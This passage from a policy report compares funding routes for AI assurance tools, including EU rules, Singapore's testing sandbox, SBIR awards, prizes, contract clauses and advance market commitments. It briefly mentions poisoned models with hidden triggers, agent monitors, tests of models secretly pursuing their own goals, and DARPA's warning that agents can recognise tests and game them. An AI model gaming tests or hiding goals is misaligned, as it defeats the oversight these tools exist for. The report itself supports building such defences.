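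A much larger group makes "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These companies must show that their products are accurate and robust and can keep logs. Most can check their own compliance without an outside body, which favours companies that sell tools over those that sell audits. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, with the technical standards unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

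Suppose a start-up raised enough money in 2024 to last until the end of 2026, expecting many customers in the summer of 2026. Merely proposing the delay could ruin its plan, because a bank that expects the delay to happen has no reason to buy compliance software yet. The delay may still lead to better tools, since a product built before the standards exist may measure the wrong thing.

### Singapore

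In 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's technology and media industries, launched AI Verify, a free toolkit that combines software tests with a checklist of how a company manages its AI. The tests measure fairness, explainability and how reliably a model works when its inputs are altered. They suit models that sort or predict, such as credit-scoring models, so a second free toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024 for language models. Companies use both voluntarily.

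A non-profit foundation now looks after AI Verify with help from large technology companies. In February 2025 the foundation and the authority began a pilot that addressed the shortage of customers more directly, by pairing 16 firms that test AI with 17 organisations already using generative AI in fields such as health care and finance. The testers got to work on a real product, which is hard for a start-up to arrange, and the organisations had their own systems tested.

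The testers reported several lessons when the results came out in May 2025. Deciding what to test was a large part of the job, because general benchmarks rarely matched the risks of a particular product. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers had to create it. They also learned more by checking the steps inside a system than by checking its final answers. For example, a hospital chatbot may give wrong advice because its search picked the wrong document.

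The last lesson was that testers needed language models to mark other models' answers, because there were too many to mark by hand, but people still had to check the marking carefully. For example, suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are bad, and the marking model misjudges 10% of both the good and the bad answers. It will flag 45 bad answers and 95 good ones, giving a failure rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

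In July 2025 Singapore made the pairing permanent as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The pilot's lessons are useful to any toolmaker, but they come from the participants' own accounts. Because the participants were volunteers, the pilot also can't show whether the organisations would have paid full price for the tests.

### What the United States has in another form

Some of these approaches have US counterparts. SBIR agencies often fund several first-phase projects on one topic and fewer second-phase ones, much as pre-commercial procurement does, but they don't have to keep two competitors until the end. The AI Cyber Challenge eliminated teams in stages and paid those that remained. NIST has a similar role to NPL's. The Pentagon's test software is free, like Inspect, but was designed mainly for image models.

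The United States largely lacks two of these features. GSA's clause lets agencies test only the AI they buy, while the Commission has the legal power to evaluate any model on sale. The United States also has no national programme that pairs testing firms with organisations that already use AI. Pairing would be cheap to copy, since an agency that now has the right to test its chatbot but no staff to do it could offer the job to a small firm that needs a first customer.

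None of these governments has published evidence on whether its money made a lasting difference. A British study could use the method that Howell and colleagues applied to Air Force awards. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so about 40 teams narrowly missed out, and the reviewers' scores would show which of them came closest. That sample is far smaller than the Air Force study's, so the British study could detect only a large effect. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, with four winners, is far too small for the method.

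No government has yet reported planting flaws to test whether the AI assurance tools it paid for work, or counted how many organisations still use them a year after the funding ended. DSIT could plant a known bias in a CV-screening system and see whether Fairground finds it, as NIST planted flaws in Wireshark to test static analysis tools. Singapore could test the products of the firms in its sandbox the same way.

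## Which instrument suits which AI assurance tool?

An instrument that works well for one tool can fail for another. The AI Cyber Challenge produced good flaw-finding software largely because a computer could check most of the answers. A prize for the best set of secret exam questions would have no such check. A funder can narrow the choice of instrument by asking five questions about the tool it wants.

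- Can a computer score success? Entrants will dispute a score that depends on opinion when millions of dollars are at stake, so a prize needs an automatic one. Where scoring takes expert judgement, a grant or contract lets the funder adjust the goal as the work goes on.
- Does a buyer exist? If customers are waiting, a small award may be enough to get a firm to a finished product. If nobody is waiting, the firm will get stuck with a working tool that it can't afford to sell, as the makers of Code Dx did at first.
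- Does the tool need private access to a model? Some tools only send questions and read answers, as any customer can. Others need the model's weights or a view of its internal activity, which only the developer can provide, and money alone won't get a small firm that access.
- How quickly does the tool go out of date? A tool with a useful life of six months can't wait three years for an award.
- Must the tester be independent of the seller? A bank that tests its own chatbot for its own purposes can hire whom it likes. If the public will rely on the result, the money should come from somebody who doesn't mind a bad one.

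### Five kinds of tool

| Tool | Automatic score? | Buyer? | Private access? | Goes out of date | Independent tester? | Best instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test harness | Partly | Yes, but free ones exist | No | Slowly, with upkeep | Not very important | Public staff or a maintenance contract |
| Failure-finding tool | Yes, with planted flaws | Yes, developers and companies that use AI | Sometimes | Within months | Yes, if others rely on the findings | A repeated prize |
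| Monitor for AI agents | Mostly, with planted misbehaviour | Yes, and more if a contract requires one | No, if it reads the agent's records | Slowly, if it reads records | Yes, for judging the monitor itself | A contract clause, after an SBIR award for the prototype |
| Hidden test set | No | Very few | No, but developers must submit their models | Within months | Yes | A grant or public contract |
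| Interpretability tool | Rarely | Few | Yes | Unpredictably | Only when used for audits | A DARPA-style programme that arranges access |

A test harness is most useful when everyone uses the same one, and Inspect, one such harness, is already free. A free harness mainly lacks steady money for upkeep, because somebody has to fix it each time a developer changes how outside software connects to a model. SBIR awards pay for new work, so they are a poor fit for upkeep. A maintenance contract like the Pentagon's with Kitware would suit it better.

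Failure-finding tools suit prizes because an organiser can plant a flaw and know the right answer. The blog post *AI safety prizes* describes a small example, in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in an open-weight model that the organisers had poisoned. Marking an entry takes seconds. A funder could repeat the contest every year with new models and new flaws, which would deal with the short life of these tools. However, organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the winning tool may be no better than its rivals at finding unexpected ones.

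Monitors for AI agents have the most natural customers, since a company that gives an agent access to its email has its own reasons to watch the agent. *AI safety prizes* suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions, with a minimum success rate and a cap on computing. Unlike a contest, a purchasing rule can give monitors a lasting market.

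Hidden test sets, like other shared benchmarks, have almost no private market. A computer can mark the answers, but people have to judge whether the questions were worth asking. SBIR's data rights would generally stop the government from publishing the questions, but a grant or contract would have to forbid the winner from selling them to a developer that wants a better score. The pooled fund that Tech Policy Press proposed could also support hidden tests without making the testers depend on one company.

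Interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, need the most patience from funders. *AI safety prizes* suggests that some interpretability problems would suit a prize but warns that the field could move on within a year. It has already moved on from sparse autoencoders, a once-popular method of splitting a model's activity into readable parts. Funding for these tools therefore needs a manager who can change the goal, as DARPA's managers can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also argues for public support, on the grounds that understanding models would make future ones easier to secure.

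The nearest thing to such a programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA promises university teams access to frontier models and computing, and plans to rewrite the research agenda every six months (*AI Forge*, 2026). The agenda covers interpretability, control of AI agents and resistance to attack, which DARPA says private companies neglect because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. Projects will run for up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA's request for ideas drew nearly 130 responses (*AI Forge*). Small firms can't lead these projects, so the programme may produce methods that nobody is responsible for turning into products.

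### One monitor, three routes

Suppose a firm with four engineers wants to build a monitor that reads an AI agent's records and alerts a person when the agent opens a file it had no reason to open. Each engineer costs $200,000 a year. The firm could take any of three routes, all starting on 1 February 2027.

The US Department of Energy has an SBIR call that closes on 1 February 2027 and pays up to $250,000 for a Phase I project of six to twelve months and up to $2 million for Phase II. Other agencies can pay a little more, up to $323,090 for Phase I, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*. If the department takes the recommended 180 days to decide on each application, a firm can start a six-month Phase I at the end of July 2027, finish in January 2028 and apply for Phase II at once. It then starts the prototype in late July 2028 and finishes two years later, so Phase III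 can begin in August 2030. The firm gets up to $2.25 million, but has to find about $400,000 to pay its engineers between the first two phases.

This timetable is optimistic. GAO found that civilian agencies issued 85% of their awards on time from 2016 to 2021, and the Defense Department 65%. If each award's timing were independent, the chance that both awards arrived on schedule would be 72% at a civilian agency and 42% at the Defense Department. NSF and NIH allow themselves longer, at 15 months per award, which would lengthen the route to five years. About a fifth of defence applicants win Phase I, and 50% to 60% of the winners who apply for Phase II succeed, according to GovDash, which sells software to contractors. At those rates, a firm that applied for both phases would have a 10% to 12% chance of winning Phase II.

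The firm could shorten the wait by a year if it already has a working prototype, because the 2026 Act that renewed SBIR lets the Energy Department waive Phase I for such firms. It could also apply for one of the new breakthrough awards as soon as its Phase II project starts, if it can find the matching money. The agency must then sign the award within 90 days of receiving the proposal, according to GovWin IQ's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized*.

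On the prize route, an agency announces a two-year contest on 1 February 2027 with $5 million in prizes. Twenty teams enter. In February 2028 the best five get $400,000 each, and a year later the winner gets $2 million and the runner-up $1 million. If the winner then takes six months to sign up its first paying customer, it will have one in August 2029.

If each team puts two engineers on the work in the first year, and each finalist four in the second, the twenty teams together spend $12 million to win $5 million, an average loss of $350,000 per team. Teams will enter only if they expect to make up the difference from customers or reputation, so this prize would work best where a market already exists.

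On the third route, suppose that on 1 February 2027 an agency publishes a draft contract clause requiring sellers of AI agents to have them monitored. GSA took 227 days to get from the first draft of its AI clause to mandatory use. At the same pace, the monitoring clause would take effect in mid-September 2027, and the first seller might buy a monitor then. A more cautious seller would wait until it had won a contract, perhaps six months later. The agency pays for none of the development, so the firm building the monitor has to raise $500,000 to $900,000 to pay its engineers until the first sale. If 200 sellers each bought a monitor for $30,000 a year, toolmakers would share $6 million a year, and the sellers would probably add the cost to their prices.

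| Route | Public money | First paying user | Wait | New Anthropic and OpenAI flagships in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR Phases I to III | $2.25 million to one firm | August 2030 | 42 months | 67 |
| Two-year prize | $5 million to five teams | August 2029 | 30 months | 48 |
| Contract clause | Almost none at first | September 2027 to March 2028 | 7 to 13 months | 12 to 22 |

The last column uses the 2026 pace of model releases. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, counted 14 flagship models from the two companies between the start of the year and 22 September, or one every 19 days. In 2023 the gap was 73 days, so the table may well understate the number of new models. Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on the web platform Vercel have a half-life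 of six weeks and that most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old.

None of the three routes is fast enough for a tool that depends on one model. Even the clause would take long enough for a dozen new flagship models to appear. A monitor that relies on patterns in a model's internal activity would need retraining for each new model, while one that reads an agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the emails it sent, could keep working with little modification.

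The clause is by far the fastest instrument, but it favours companies that already have a product, and a start-up with only an idea would probably lose to them. An agency could avoid this by announcing the clause when it funds prototypes and enforcing it later. For example, it could sign Phase II contracts in summer 2027 and make the clause binding in January 2029. Investors would then know when to expect customers, provided the agency kept to the date. Such dates can slip, as the European Union's proposal to delay its rules for high-risk AI shows.

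### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product, or to subsidise its price, if somebody makes one that meets a published specification. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in 2007 to top up the price of the first doses of pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Three vaccines had qualified by 2020, and more than 150 million children had received one. A company earns nothing from a commitment until somebody uses its product, whereas a prize winner can stop work after collecting the money.

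A commitment for an agent monitor might have these terms:

- The specification: A public laboratory tests each monitor on 20,000 recorded agent runs that its maker has never seen, 500 of which contain planted misbehaviour. The monitor must catch at least 90% of the bad runs and flag no more than 0.1% of the good ones, using only the agent's records.
- Retests: Every six months the laboratory prepares new runs from agents built on recent models. A monitor that fails loses its subsidy until it passes.
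- The price: A federal office pays $10,000 for a year's licence and the fund adds $20,000, for up to 1,000 licences. The fund therefore needs $20 million. Afterwards the maker must keep selling to federal offices at $10,000 for five years.
- Competition: No maker can collect more than 60% of the money.
- The end date: If no monitor passes by the end of 2029, the promise lapses.

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the catch rate. Suppose an office's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that just met the specification would catch nine of the ten and raise about ten false alarms, which one person could check. With a 1% limit, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

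The $20 million would otherwise fund about nine firms through both SBIR phases at the Energy Department's rates. Under the commitment, the government pays only for the laboratory's work if no monitor passes, whereas the nine awards might produce only prototypes that nobody buys. But a federal agency generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so Congress would have to set aside the $20 million at the start. The specification is also hard to get right. If it is too easy to meet, the government will subsidise weak monitors for years, and if it is too hard, no firm will try.

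Several writers on AI safety like advance market commitments. *AI safety prizes* proposes a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. Such a device is easier to specify than a monitor, because engineers can describe it in great technical detail. One commenter on the post was sceptical of essay prizes but thought advance market commitments were especially worth trying.

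### Published proposals

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) set out the most detailed British plan in *Assuring growth*. They argued that firms held back because they didn't know what the rules would be, which tools customers would want, or whether demand would arrive in time to repay their research. They proposed £10 million in seed grants, free public computing and £50 million for prizes and other pull funding, with private donors adding more. One £10 million prize would have gone to techniques for proving facts about a model without revealing it. They also wanted a three-year path to mandatory standards.

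Their case relied partly on a Juniper Ventures forecast that the world market for assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year for seven years, which few industries have ever done. The government chose a much smaller plan, the £11 million fund in its 2025 roadmap.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) suggests moving 5% to 10% of existing US federal funding for AI research into assurance and security. It would match the instrument to the maturity of the technology, with fast grants for basic research, DARPA programmes for risky projects, and advance market commitments where engineers can define clear milestones. A consortium of agencies, companies and universities would handle access. Companies would contribute models and computing, and in return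 keep full commercial rights to the results. AI Forge now follows part of this design.

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono praised IARPA's TrojAI programme for working on exactly the right problem, hidden triggers in models, but thought it too small and too distant from the developers. He proposed a new federal office with $250 million for a pilot in which red teams would try to poison models and blue teams would try to stop them. Two months after its creation, the office would sign fourteen contracts of $10 million and three of $15 million, using 74% of the money. This schedule leaves one month between the call for proposals and the contracts, while the Defense Department misses its six-month target for about a third of its SBIR awards. Miyazono would avoid some of the delay by using other transactions, which are agreements exempt from most procurement rules.

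Purchasing proposals mostly try to tie contracts to test results. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the defence and homeland security departments write acceptable failure rates into their agreements for AI prototypes. The tests would check whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own and whether safeguards would hold if it did. Developers whose models exceeded the agreed rates could not win the production contract. The agreements would also set how much access testers get and how many tests they run.

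Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 tests without a failure, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If a contract sets a limit this strict but allows only 50 tests, they can't show with that confidence that the model meets it.

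The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends safety thresholds in Pentagon purchases, repeated tests after purchase and a shared store of benchmarks. But the Pentagon may not have the staff to run the tests. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the department halved its operational testing office while speeding up its adoption of AI.

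Brundage and colleagues see purchasing rules as a middle course between regulating the whole industry and doing nothing. They also propose that governments require their frontier AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI. Insurers would then want test results before setting a price, which could bring assurance firms paying customers without the government writing any tests.

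Some ideas would reward vendors for paperwork. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the factsheets that vendors fill in for public buyers, raised with interviewees the idea of a "GovAI Stamp of Approval" based on a factsheet's quality. A good score would show only that the vendor had written a good factsheet. Critics found the same weakness in the Common Criteria.

Prizes have support in Congress but no funding. The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026, as summarised by Senator Booker's office (2026), would direct NSF to offer prizes of at least $1 million, and possible topics include explaining how AI systems reach their answers. The House version, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu in February, provides no funds, according to congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. In Britain,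 ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme on AI agents that combines research grants with an open "Arena", where anyone can compete for prizes worth millions of pounds.

Commenters on *AI safety prizes* doubted that large sums matter much. One thought that some well-paid essay contests had produced little, while a cheap book review competition had been very good at finding talent. This commenter argued that organisers should put more effort into finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. Essay contests are a poor guide to software prizes, though, because building a monitor takes a team much longer than writing an essay.

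### Where the objections hold

Governments buy only a small share of the world's AI. Gartner, a market research firm, expects AI spending of $2.59 trillion in 2026 (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026). The SBIR and STTR awards of 2023, across all subjects, equal 0.17% of that. This small share is a strong objection to any plan that relies on purchasing power to change how frontier developers train their models. The Orange Book failed partly for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues accept that no purchasing policy would fully address the risks of frontier AI.

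The objection is much weaker for toolmakers, because their market is tiny by comparison. A fifth of the $20 million commitment described above would pay a firm's four engineers for five years. Private demand may also grow soon. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

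Sellers will also build to the test. That does no harm if passing the test is the same as doing the job, as with encryption or a standard format for an agent's records, but it is a serious problem for tests of behaviour. DARPA's agenda for AI Forge warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test and game it, and that leaked questions spoil benchmarks. It calls for tests that change as the systems do, including sudden disruptions in the middle of a task. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* likewise concludes that assurance frameworks need a regular update process. Changing the tests costs money every year, but funders often pay for a benchmark only once.

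Developers of commercial models could completely block interpretability tools and the best detectors of hidden triggers by refusing auditors access to the models' internal activity. Contracts help only a little, because the GSA clause gives access to the product an agency buys but not to the model's weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps in the UK's rules.

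Toolmakers can avoid part of the problem by developing their methods on open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A model that far behind is good enough for building a tool, but testing it can't show whether a particular closed model is safe. Harnesses and monitors that work from records need almost no help from the model's developer.

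Political criteria have already entered federal purchasing through the rules on "ideological content". Officials who spend their testing time on political bias have less left for safety. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which deals with AI in poorer countries, is more hopeful, arguing that purchasing requirements survive changes of government better than separate AI laws do and can build up local testing skills. Routine requirements are more likely to survive than contentious ones. An incoming administration has little reason to abolish a rule that AI agents must keep records, but it may well rewrite a definition of neutrality. Politics can also affect prizes and grants, since officials choose the topics, but these finish sooner and don't bind every seller.

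Finally, public money may replace private money. Investors already back companies that test models, control agents and look for weaknesses, according to *AI Safety* (2026), a summary by the market research firm New Market Pitch. Its examples include Gray Swan and the interpretability company Goodfire. The money goes mostly to tools that solve an immediate problem for companies using AI. A grant for an ordinary commercial agent monitor could pay for something investors would have funded anyway, as Wallsten found with SBIR in the 1990s. Howell's work on Energy Department grants suggests that the risk is smaller for new firms that are short of money.

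The objection is weak for hidden test sets, because investors cannot earn a return on questions that must stay secret and that anyone may benefit from. It is strong for the audits that the six companies have promised to buy, because a government that funded them would be covering costs that some of the world's richest companies had agreed to pay.
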